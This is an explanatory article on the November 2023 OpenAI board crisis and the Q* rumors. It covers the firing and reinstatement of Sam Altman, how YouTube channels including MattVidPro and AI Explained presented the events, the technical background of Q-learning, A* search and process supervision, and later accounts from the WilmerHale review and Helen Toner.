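# MattVidPro's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the Q* rumors

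## The MattVidPro channel and OpenAI's board

MattVidPro AI is an American YouTube channel that explains artificial intelligence products and news to a general audience. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that researchers had alerted the board to a breakthrough on a project named Q* (pronounced "Q star") just before the firing. It is hard to establish how the channel presented these events because its videos about them have not been found.

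### The channel

The host, who goes by Matt, opened the account in February 2013. In the channel's description, he still welcomes visitors to "MattVideoProductions" and says he aims to make useful and interesting technology content, improve his video quality over time and build a community around technology. The channel had 614 videos, 294,000 subscribers and 41.2 million views on 27 June 2025, according to *MattVidPro AI YouTube Channel Stats*, a page from vidIQ, which sells analytics to YouTube creators. Videos averaged about 67,000 views and 25 minutes in length, and Matt was uploading roughly five a month.

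Two undated marketing lists give lower subscriber counts, probably because they are older. Skim AI's *Top Ten AI YouTubers You Need to Follow in 2025* gives 278,000, and AWISEE's *Best AI YouTubers to Follow in 2025 & Collaborate With* gives 285,000. Searches found no count after June 2025 and none for late 2023, so the size of the audience during the crisis is unknown.

Other sites mostly describe the channel's coverage of AI tools. *Learn AI from YouTube*, a list from the AI product directory There's AI For That, traces Matt's AI coverage back to the release of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, which he taught viewers to use before moving on to other generative tools. Skim AI describes a channel about storytelling, synthetic voices and art, and how people can make money from them. The Reflex, a site that reposts videos, has both a video in which Matt looks at Magi-1, Sand AI's open-source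 video generator, and a roundup of AI news that starts with a free online demonstration of how language models work. A story like Altman's firing would fit more easily into such a roundup than into a product review.

Matt invites brands to write to him about sponsorship. He made the same offer in another version of the description, on an undated page titled *MattVidPro AI*. He does not say there what he earns or who has paid him. vidIQ estimates monthly earnings of $710 to $2,100, but its daily estimates rise and fall with views, at about $5 to $15 per thousand. They appear to come from a formula for advertising revenue and contain no information about sponsors.

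### The missing videos

Searches turned up no MattVidPro video, livestream, transcript or post about the firing, Q* or the aftermath of either. The searches did not cover the channel's list of YouTube uploads, so relevant videos may well exist.

Without Matt's own dated words, nobody can tell how he handled the story, including which news reports he relied on, whether he presented the talk of a dangerous breakthrough as fact or rumor, and whether he returned to the subject once more was known. His usual subjects are weak evidence of his opinions, since a person who enjoys new AI tools may still sympathize with a cautious board. What other YouTubers said that week doesn't show what he thought.

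The background to the story is much better documented. Anyone explaining the firing to a general audience in November 2023 first had to explain what made OpenAI an unusual company.

### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the Associated Press article *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (Fortune, 2023). Training large AI models soon required more money than donors were giving, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit that could take money from investors and offer employees a stake. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and in January 2023 announced a further investment, which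 news outlets put at $10 billion.

The nonprofit kept control through a chain of ownership. Its directors governed the nonprofit, which owned a management company that ran the business Microsoft and the others had invested in. Investors had a claim on future profits but no vote on who should be chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. OpenAI warned investors in writing that the business might never make a profit, and advised them to think of their money as something close to a donation.

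OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and, unlike directors of an ordinary company, had no shareholders who could vote them out. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and could lawfully make a decision that cost investors a great deal of money if they believed the mission required it. In practice, their power was limited because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and its employees held stakes whose value depended on the business doing well. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking either group, but it could not make Microsoft keep supporting the company or make the staff stay.

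Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier that year, and the remaining directors had not replaced them. A majority was four votes, so the three outsiders needed at least one of Altman's colleagues to vote with them to remove him.

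### What the board was supposed to guard

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on a system's performance, regardless of whether it is conscious or thinks as a person does. Because the system must outperform humans at "most" such work, a program that excelled at mathematics and little else would not qualify.

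The charter contains no test for AGI, though, and no method for measuring how much of the world's valuable work a system can do. OpenAI left the board to decide when it had built AGI. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had a license that covered only technology short of AGI, so it would have no right under that license to a system the board declared to be AGI. A rumor that researchers were close to AGI therefore concerned both the board's powers and a contract worth billions of dollars.

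OpenAI also expressed concern in the charter that the last stages of AGI development could turn into a race that left no time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it.

### Why people thought of safety first

Given this history, the safety explanation, that the board fired Altman over his handling of AI risks, seemed plausible before anyone had produced evidence for it. OpenAI had given its directors power over the business so that they could put the mission ahead of profit. In 2023, about five months before the board fired him, Altman cited that power as a safeguard: "The board can fire me. That's important." The quotation appears in the description of AI in Context's *You should, unfortunately, be worried about Sam Altman*, a video from 80,000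 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and works on AI risk.

The directors' work also suggested that safety was a factor. Sutskever had co-led an OpenAI team since July 2023 that was looking for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and Toner was an AI policy researcher. By 20 November, *Last Week in AI #246* (Last Week in AI, 2023) had attributed the firing to a series of disagreements over safety and commercialization, and had reported a clash between Altman and Sutskever in particular. But three days later, an Associated Press article in Fortune still described the firing as mostly unexplained.

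The board's mission was a good reason to take the safety explanation seriously, but it was weak evidence that the explanation was true. Directors with a safety mission can also dismiss a chief executive for ordinary reasons, such as a breakdown of trust. The candor explanation was that the board fired Altman because it could not rely on what he told it, and this fit OpenAI's structure equally well. Outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from the people who run it, and if those people mislead them, they cannot supervise safety or much else.

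The two explanations can therefore overlap. A chief executive who withheld information about a safety review would give the board grounds to dismiss him under both, while one who misled it about a purely financial matter would damage its trust without any dispute over the dangers of AI. A commentator could tell these cases apart only by knowing what the directors had objected to, which was not in OpenAI's charter or ownership chart.

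## Altman's firing and return, 17 to 22 November 2023

The board stated its objection to Altman in one sentence on Friday 17 November and did not publicly explain it before he returned. Reporters and YouTubers had to rely on that sentence, posts by the people involved, and leaks from inside OpenAI.

### Friday: the board's statement

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave his job and his board seat. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated, but said they no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company while they looked for a permanent successor.

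According to the same announcement, Brockman would step down as board chair but stay at the company. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon cited a report from The Information, a technology news site, that three researchers were also leaving. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that assessed the potential dangers of AI.

Brockman then posted a timeline on X, and the narrator of *Altman Out*, a YouTube video made just after the firing, read much of it aloud. On Thursday night, Sutskever had texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon on Friday, and Murati had learned of the planned firing. When Altman joined the video call, every director except Brockman was there, and Sutskever told him that they were firing him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call. A few minutes later Brockman learned that he was losing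 his board seat, although the directors considered him vital to the company.

Brockman had not been on Altman's call, so he must have heard about it from someone else, presumably Altman. His post described in detail how the board had acted but not why. The next morning, O'Brien (2023) opened an Associated Press report with the board's phrase about candor.

At a hastily arranged staff meeting after the firing, employees asked Sutskever whether it was a coup or a hostile takeover. He said he could understand the word but disagreed with it, and that the board had been "doing its duty to the mission of the non-profit". When someone asked whether such removals were a good way to govern the company, he conceded that the method was not ideal. The public knew of this exchange only through The Information, which heard about it from people in the room.

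### The weekend: talks about a return

In a memo to staff that leaked on Saturday, an OpenAI executive said that "malfeasance" was not the cause of Altman's firing. By that evening, unnamed sources were telling reporters that the directors were discussing his return and had agreed in principle to resign. Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest pass. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, planned to rehire him and Brockman. Press accounts of the talks agreed that Altman wanted a new board and a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. A second YouTube video, *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, described the statement as the sticking point. If so, the directors were more willing to give up their seats than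 to withdraw their complaint. That would suggest they believed the complaint, though it would not reveal what it was.

The talks failed, and on Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief executive. Murati had held the post from 17 to 19 November, according to *Wild Times at OpenAI, Do Generative AI and Politics Mix?*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Shear held it until the 21st.

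### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Shear introduced himself in a long post on X at 1 a.m. California time. Shear (2023) wrote that the board had handled the process and communications around the firing "very badly" and had seriously damaged trust. He promised to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report within 30 days, to talk to employees, investors and customers, and to reform the management team. He also said he would push for governance changes if what he learned justified them. In a postscript, he addressed the reason for the firing.

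Early that same morning, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. Marketing AI Institute quoted him as saying they would lead "a new advanced AI research team" there with other colleagues from OpenAI. Axios updated its story on Shear's appointment, *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), to include the news.

OpenAI employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Reports from that Monday give different totals because people kept signing. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) reported more than 500 signatures from over 700 employees, while Zahn's *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) reported about 600. The total eventually reached 745 of roughly 770 employees.

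Sutskever was among the signatories. He had told Altman of the firing on Friday and defended it to the staff, but on Monday he posted that he regretted taking part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman replied with a heart. The post surprised people who had seen Sutskever as the leader of a safety revolt, though he did not say that the board's complaint was false. He may have regretted the firing because of the damage it was doing, as most of the company was threatening to quit by Monday.

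### Tuesday night: the reinstatement

Late on 21 November in California (22 November on the East Coast), OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, were joining a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct.

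Fortune (2023) attributed the outcome to the threat of a brain drain. Nadella had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV. These offers made the staff's threat to leave credible. The board lost because it could not keep the company running without its staff, so its defeat is weak evidence about whether Altman had been candid.

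Shear welcomed the deal, although it ended his job after about 72 hours. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he called it "the pathway that maximized safety". He did not say in the post what he meant by safety, and the remark does not explain why the board had fired Altman on Friday.

### The case for a safety dispute

People who thought that week that safety concerns explained the firing could point to Sutskever's statements and behavior. In a clip from a recent appearance alongside Altman, he said that a sufficiently capable AI could cure all disease or create a disease worse than any before it. An extract in The Atlantic from a forthcoming book described him leading colleagues in a chant of "feel the AGI" at a holiday party and burning a wooden effigy of an AI with the wrong goals.

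Several news organizations also reported a split inside the company. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cited a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that the board and Altman had disagreed about safety, commercialization and the speed of development. Tech.co's *Why Was Sam Altman Fired?* cited technology journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources said some directors wanted a more cautious approach than Altman's. It also cited a Verge report of tension between OpenAI's research and product arms.

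Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic supplied the most detail. They traced the strain to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which one faction thought had come too early. ChatGPT was so popular that OpenAI diverted computing power from research to keep it running. After the launch of GPT-4, a more capable model, customers tried to exploit a $20 free credit, and managers moved some of the small trust and safety staff to work on fraud. The programmer Willison wrote in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* on 20 November that this reporting "strongly supports the theory" of a conflict between speed to market and cautious progress toward AGI.

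The reports made a convincing case that the company was divided, but the division was at least a year old and cannot alone explain why the directors acted on 17 November. Two more recent events might help explain the timing. At a developer conference that month, Altman had announced customized versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build, and members of the safety team reportedly feared that these would turn into autonomous agents. In October, according to Bloomberg, he had also reduced Sutskever's role at the company. The reduced role gave Sutskever a personal grievance as well as a principled one, and outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered.

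The argument online also involved effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, links to an explainer that connects Toner with a quarrel between effective altruists and effective accelerationists, or "e/acc", who want AI development to go faster. This is weak evidence about the firing, and nobody had published an account of Toner's reasoning.

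### The board's wording and Shear's denial

The directors' statement fits the candor explanation better. They complained about Altman's communications and used the word "safety" only when describing Murati's duties. But they also wrote that OpenAI existed to make AGI benefit all humanity, so the "responsibilities" they said he had hindered could include overseeing safety. The Information reported, and Silicon UK repeated, that Sutskever told staff Altman's behavior and his dealings with the board had undermined the directors' ability to supervise AI development. If he was right, the safety and candor explanations overlapped.

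Shear's postscript was the most direct public evidence against the safety explanation. He wrote that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that "their reasoning was completely different from that".

The natural reading of Shear's sentence is that the directors had told him about a problem other than safety. Some readers argued that he would have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part at all. The sentence does allow for a board that had no dispute with Altman over a particular product or test but no longer trusted what he told it about such things. But that reading relies heavily on one adjective in a postscript written at one in the morning, and the phrase "completely different" counts against it.

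It is unclear how much Shear knew. He was reporting what others had told him, after a single day of conversations, and he needed to calm employees and customers. In his next sentence, he wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. However, he took the dangers of AI seriously. He had publicly favored slowing its development, and in an earlier interview he had put the probability of catastrophe at between 5 and 50 percent. When a user asked under the post for his stance on AI safety, he answered, "It's important." Others asked what the board's reasoning had been, but the archived thread contains no reply from him to that question.

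### What other YouTube channels told viewers

Three videos from those days show how YouTubers other than Matt covered the events. The same person apparently narrated *Altman Out* and the video about Shear and Microsoft, since the second refers to an account of the firing in "my previous video", but neither transcript identifies the channel. The third is by Matthew Berman, who runs an AI channel under his own name.

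In *Altman Out*, the narrator named a source for most claims and was open about guessing. The narrator first leaned toward safety as the explanation for the firing, reasoning that if Altman's lack of candor had hindered the board, it must have hindered the building of safe AGI. That goes further than the board's statement, because the board was also responsible for finances, appointments and much else. The narrator then said "something definitely doesn't add up here," because Madry had taken charge of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks only about three weeks earlier, and it would be odd for him to resign over a firing meant to make the company safer.

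Other inferences in the video were weaker. The narrator ruled out the excitement around the developer conference as a cause because Sutskever had reposted Altman's announcement of it, though people often share their employer's news whatever they think of it. The narrator wondered whether a recent remark by Altman about pushing back "the veil of ignorance" referred to a small trial version of GPT-5, and whether the board had approved its training, but admitted that "we simply don't know" until Altman or the board explained.

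The narrator later presented one guess as fact. Brockman's timeline does not say how long Altman's call lasted. The narrator estimated about 15 minutes from the noon start and the 12:19 text to Brockman, then referred to "the 15 minute firing" in the next video.

The next video, *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, dates from Monday 20 November, judging by its contents. The narrator described at length the reports of a split between Altman and Sutskever, crediting Bloomberg and The Atlantic. The narrator then read out Shear's denial and took it as pointing back to the original charge of dishonesty. Without giving a source, the narrator also reported "strong hints" that the immediate cause of the firing was Altman's lack of candor about raising money for a new chip company. Near the end, the narrator presented two posts by current or former employees about Sutskever's motives,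 without choosing between them. One accused him of caring only about ego and power, and the other credited him with a near-sacred duty to prevent doom.

Berman's video came out on Saturday 18 November. Its description links to the board's statement and to seven posts on X, including three by Altman, two by Swisher and one by Brockman. It is harder to establish what Berman said, because the surviving text, Video Highlight's *Sam Altman Fired UPDATES*, is a machine-made summary. In it, Berman suggests that the dispute may have been about the pace of releases and the pursuit of profit, and notes that the board had offered no evidence for its charge. He also appears to side with Altman, calling the management changes absurd. But the summary doesn't reliably identify who is speaking. In one passage, "the speaker" thanks people for their support and promises that greater things are coming, but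 these lines are from Brockman's post, which Berman was evidently reading aloud.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *[New] Context on the OpenAI Board’s Initial Decision to Fire Sam Altman*, a podcast recorded at noon on 21 November, hours before the reinstatement, the host, Nathan, drew on his time in the group that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous behavior. He had seen how the board dealt with safety concerns then. His experience is relevant to how closely the directors had supervised GPT-4, but he was not present when they decided to fire Altman.

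## The Q* reports and the claims of an AGI breakthrough

On Wednesday 22 November, hours after OpenAI announced Altman's return, Reuters published a new account of why he had lost his job. Two unnamed people told it that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of an AI discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters identified the project as Q*.

### The reports and their sources

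Reuters' sources made a narrower claim than most retellings did. In the final version of *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), they called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, which included worries about selling new technology before understanding its consequences. The reporters had not seen the letter, the people who wrote it did not respond to them, and the sources did not specify which dangers it described. One source said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level. The source also said some people at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Reuters could not verify what Q* could do.

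Anyone who made a video from the first version of the Reuters story was working from claims that Reuters soon weakened. That version reported that Murati had told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". In a version that the Jerusalem Post carried, Reuters wrote only that she had mentioned Q* and a letter to the board before the weekend's events. The final version attributed this to an internal message that one source had described, and included an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that Murati had only alerted staff to media stories. Reuters also changed its opening from researchers who "sent" the board a letter to researchers who "wrote" one, and changed its report that Altman told a summit he believed AGI was in sight to "major advances".

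The Information published its own story that night, which its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo later called "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. According to The Information, senior researchers had used a technical advance led by Sutskever to build a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Sutskever developed reservations about the technology in the months after the advance and started his safety team in July. The advance was at least four months old when the board fired Altman, so it is unlikely to have triggered the firing on its own. A newer result could have renewed the alarm, and The Verge mentioned a recent internal demonstration of Q* but gave no date.

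### The disputed letter

The Verge, in *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), quoted a person familiar with the matter who contradicted Reuters, saying that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the firing. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reported that two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied that it had received the letter. They said it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

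OpenAI's on-the-record statement was much weaker. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, said that "Mira told employees what the media reports were about" and that Murati had not commented on their accuracy. The Verge presented this as a refutation. Commenters in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, correctly pointed out that it did not deny the letter's existence, since Bolton had addressed only what Murati told the staff.

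The report of the letter and the denial both rely on unnamed sources, and The Verge's source may be one of The Messenger's two. People who knew the board's thinking were well placed to know what it had received, though they may have wanted to play down an embarrassing story. Both accounts could be true if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors, but in that case the letter could not have been a reason for firing Altman.

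### Existence, importance and cause

Commentators often merged three claims: that Q* existed, that it was a step toward AGI, and that it caused the firing. IBTimes UK's "OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*" reported the denial, but also said that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a model that threatened humanity. Reuters had reported no planned release and no such motive. WinBuzzer's "Is OpenAI's Q* AI Model a Threat to Humanity" (2023), an article about a video by the YouTuber David Shapiro, said that Q* stood out for its "level of self-awareness". Reuters' source, by contrast, had described a program that solved school mathematics problems.

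The claim that Q* existed had the strongest evidence. Two news organizations had described it, and about a week after his return Altman told The Verge that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak" (Western Balkans University reposted the interview). The Decoder's "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q* project" treated this as indirect confirmation, because Altman could easily have dismissed an invented story. This reading is reasonable, although he confirmed no details.

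BGR's "Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough" also reported that Murati had said in the interview that the week's events had nothing to do with safety. The interviewer had asked her whether OpenAI's approach to safety work would change, so her answer is weak evidence about the board's motives.

The claim that Q* was a step toward AGI depended on the opinions of unnamed employees, passed on by one source. Solving school problems fell far short of the charter's definition of AGI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI hype, mocked the supposed breakthrough by pointing to Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's technology and had claimed that Australia does not exist. But errors in a released product reveal little about an unreleased research model. Knight (2023) made the more useful objection in a newsletter that, even if Q* made ChatGPT better at mathematics,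 it was unclear why that would help AI systems evade human control.

The claim that Q* caused the firing had the least support. For it to be true, the letter had to exist, reach the directors and influence them, and no reporter had seen the letter.

### Why school mathematics interested researchers

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its answers to the same question can vary. This matters more in a math problem with one right answer than in an essay, which can continue in many acceptable ways. Errors also accumulate over multiple steps. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it will get a five-step problem entirely right only about 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is about 95 percent. A calculator is more accurate, but a person has to turn the problem into sums first. A model that reliably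 solves unfamiliar problems must either make very few errors or catch them, and researchers hoped that this ability would carry over to science.

Mathematics also makes training easier because a computer can check the answers. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, compared this kind of training with that of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first imitated expert players, then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself, scored by wins and losses. Karpathy noted that language tasks in general have no such simple score. This is a good reason to doubt that success at school mathematics would quickly spread to most human work.

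### Guesses about the method

The name suggested a combination of two older techniques, Q-learning and A* search. "Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated this guess within days. Huang (2023) presented the rumored model to YouTube viewers in "What Is Q* in AI".

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, the program stores a value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward. After acting, it updates the value:

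new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α controls how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the program receives a reward of 1 for completing the second step and nothing for the first. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and start both steps' values at 0. On the first attempt, step one stays at 0 because it brings no reward and step two's value is still 0. Step two then rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second attempt, step one rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and step two to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. After many attempts the values approach 0.9 and 1, so the first step has a high value although it brings no immediate reward. Researchers write Q* for the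 values under the best possible strategy, which is one possible origin of the project's name.

A* (pronounced "A star") is a method for finding the shortest route to a goal. For each partial route, it adds the distance so far to an estimate of the remaining distance, and extends the route with the lowest total. A route that has covered 5 kilometers with an estimated 1 to go (total 6) takes priority over one that has covered 3 with an estimated 4 to go (total 7). If the estimates are never too high, A* finds the shortest route. In a language model, the partial routes could be unfinished solutions to a problem, and the model would pursue the most promising line of reasoning and drop the others. But "Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough" also quoted a comment that academics had published many papers on similar combinations in the previous six months, so combining the two techniques would not in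 itself have been a startling discovery.

Process supervision had a firmer basis in OpenAI's published work. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper from May 2023, compared two ways of training a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions. With outcome supervision, the reward model learned only from whether final answers were correct, so it could favor a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. With process supervision, it learned from people's judgments of each step. A version of GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. On a sample of competition problems from the MATH test, the picked solution was correct for 78 percent of problems with process supervision and 72 percent with outcome supervision.

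OpenAI had already published results on those problems, which are harder than grade-school ones, so if the reports were accurate, the excitement about Q* must have come from how it solved problems or how reliably it did so. The researchers had not used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, but they called doing so "a natural next step", and Q* could have been that step.

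### Two videos about Q*

The YouTube channel AI Explained, whose narrator goes by Philip, built its theory on this paper. In the video "Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?", Philip noted that Reuters had mentioned an "AI scientist" team, formed from OpenAI's Code Gen and Math Gen teams, and that Altman had once praised Math Gen's work on process supervision. Sutskever, whom The Information credited with the advance, co-wrote the paper. The Information had also described experiments with "test-time computation", giving a finished model more computing power while it answers.

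Philip traced that idea to a 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced about 8,000 grade-school problems. The researchers had one model generate many solutions and a second model choose among them. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly outperformed one with 175 billion. He suggested that Q* combined this approach with process supervision.

Philip's evidence was circumstantial, and he treated it that way. He said his theory did not explain the name, called his guesses about it "speculative and tenuous", and admitted he might be entirely wrong. He expected a big step forward in narrow fields such as mathematics, but "in no way yet a solution for AGI". He made one error when he told viewers that OpenAI had denied that the letter precipitated the firing, since the company's spokesperson had not gone that far.

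In the description of his video "What Is Q*? The Leaked AGI BREAKTHROUGH That Almost Killed OpenAI", Matthew Berman called Q* "the revolutionary AGI breakthrough that has been leaked from OpenAI", then asked, "Is it AGI?" Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the video garbles the name as "QAR", so it is more reliable for his topics than for his exact words. According to the summary, he said that the researchers' letter led to Altman's firing and that the board would rather have shut the company down than release the technology. The summary mentions OpenAI's supposed denial only later.

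The two YouTubers used much of the same research. Both discussed process supervision and STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. They differed more in how they handled weak evidence. Berman's summary includes Altman's comments on whether AI is a tool or a "creature" among the events leading up to the firing. Philip, who had watched the whole clip, told viewers that Altman was saying he was glad people now saw AI as a tool.

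Berman also linked to a Reddit thread about whether a "leaked explanation" of what Sutskever had seen was real. The summary's claims about AI decrypting text without the key probably came from that leak, as they do not appear in Reuters' story. The link let viewers see that the leak's authenticity was in doubt, but an anonymous document could not support claims about a secret project without independent confirmation.

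### Strawberry and o1

Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Altman again declined to discuss Q* in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, although he conceded that OpenAI had a problem with leaks. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project code-named Strawberry, which had formerly been called Q*. OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that connection.

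On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, linked to the rumored Strawberry. They spend more time on a problem before responding and generate reasoning that users cannot see. The link is well established. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces the three as researchers who worked on Project Strawberry. Willison (2024) also quoted Brown's explanation of the code name: "We just chose a random word."

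The new models fit the more careful guesses of November 2023 fairly well. In OpenAI's talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three contributors to o1 explained that the model used reinforcement learning to develop its reasoning, including breaking problems into smaller steps and correcting errors. Philip had expected OpenAI to combine step-by-step reasoning with more computing power when answering, and Knight had relayed a similar theory involving reinforcement learning. The talk's published summary does not mention A* or step-by-step human labels, so it does not confirm those parts of the theories.

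If Reuters was right about the name, Q* was a real project that led to an important advance in AI reasoning. In that case, the employees who saw it as a step toward AGI had a stronger argument than the YouTubers who treated it as AGI already. Sequoia Capital described o1 as better at mathematics than at writing essays. The release of o1 provided no new evidence that the board had received a letter.

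In AI Explained's *ChatGPT o1 - First Reaction and In-Depth Analysis*, Philip told viewers they might know o1 by its "previous names of Strawberry and Q*". He did not hedge the connection to Q*, though it was less certain than the one to Strawberry.

An anonymous leak that Berman covered before o1's release fared worse. According to Video Highlight's summary of "Anon Leaks NEW Details About Q*", the leaker described a system that scored whole answers by how well they matched a question and searched for the best one among abstract representations instead of strings of text. OpenAI described o1 as a model that learned to reason through a problem in steps, and its published account did not support the leaker's description.

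## What later evidence showed about the firing

Altman had agreed to an internal investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Over the next two and a half years, former directors and executives gave their own accounts, several under oath.

### The WilmerHale review, March 2024

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between the directors and Altman. They found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. They also concluded that the board's announcement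 of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons.

These findings support the explanation that the directors fired Altman because they believed he had not been candid with them, but they don't establish whether he had misled anyone. OpenAI's summary neither gives an example of a false statement by Altman nor clears him of making one. The lawyers found that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also said the directors had acted hurriedly, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

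OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome. The new board commissioned the review, decided what to publish and returned Altman to his board seat when it announced the results. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the full report remained private and quotes Taylor, the new chair, as saying that the old board had "acted in good faith". That concession makes the summary more credible, because a company that wanted only to vindicate Altman had little reason to include it. The board that now unanimously backed Altman also included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him.

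The phrase "product safety" is fairly narrow, however. It covers a director's worry that a model is too dangerous to release. But if a director complains that the chief executive gives false answers about how the company checks its models, the lawyers could reasonably call that a loss of trust. Toner made a complaint of this kind two months later.

### Toner's interview and the departures of May 2024

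Toner gave her first long account of the firing on the podcast The TED AI Show, in an episode published on 28 May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that she denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said Altman had for years withheld information from them, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright. He always had an innocent-sounding explanation, she said, but eventually all four directors who voted against him stopped believing him.

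Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. In October 2023, she had co-published a paper that presented the approach to safety at Anthropic, a rival AI company, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said Altman responded by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Two executives had also told the board about a toxic atmosphere and given it evidence of what they considered lying and manipulation.

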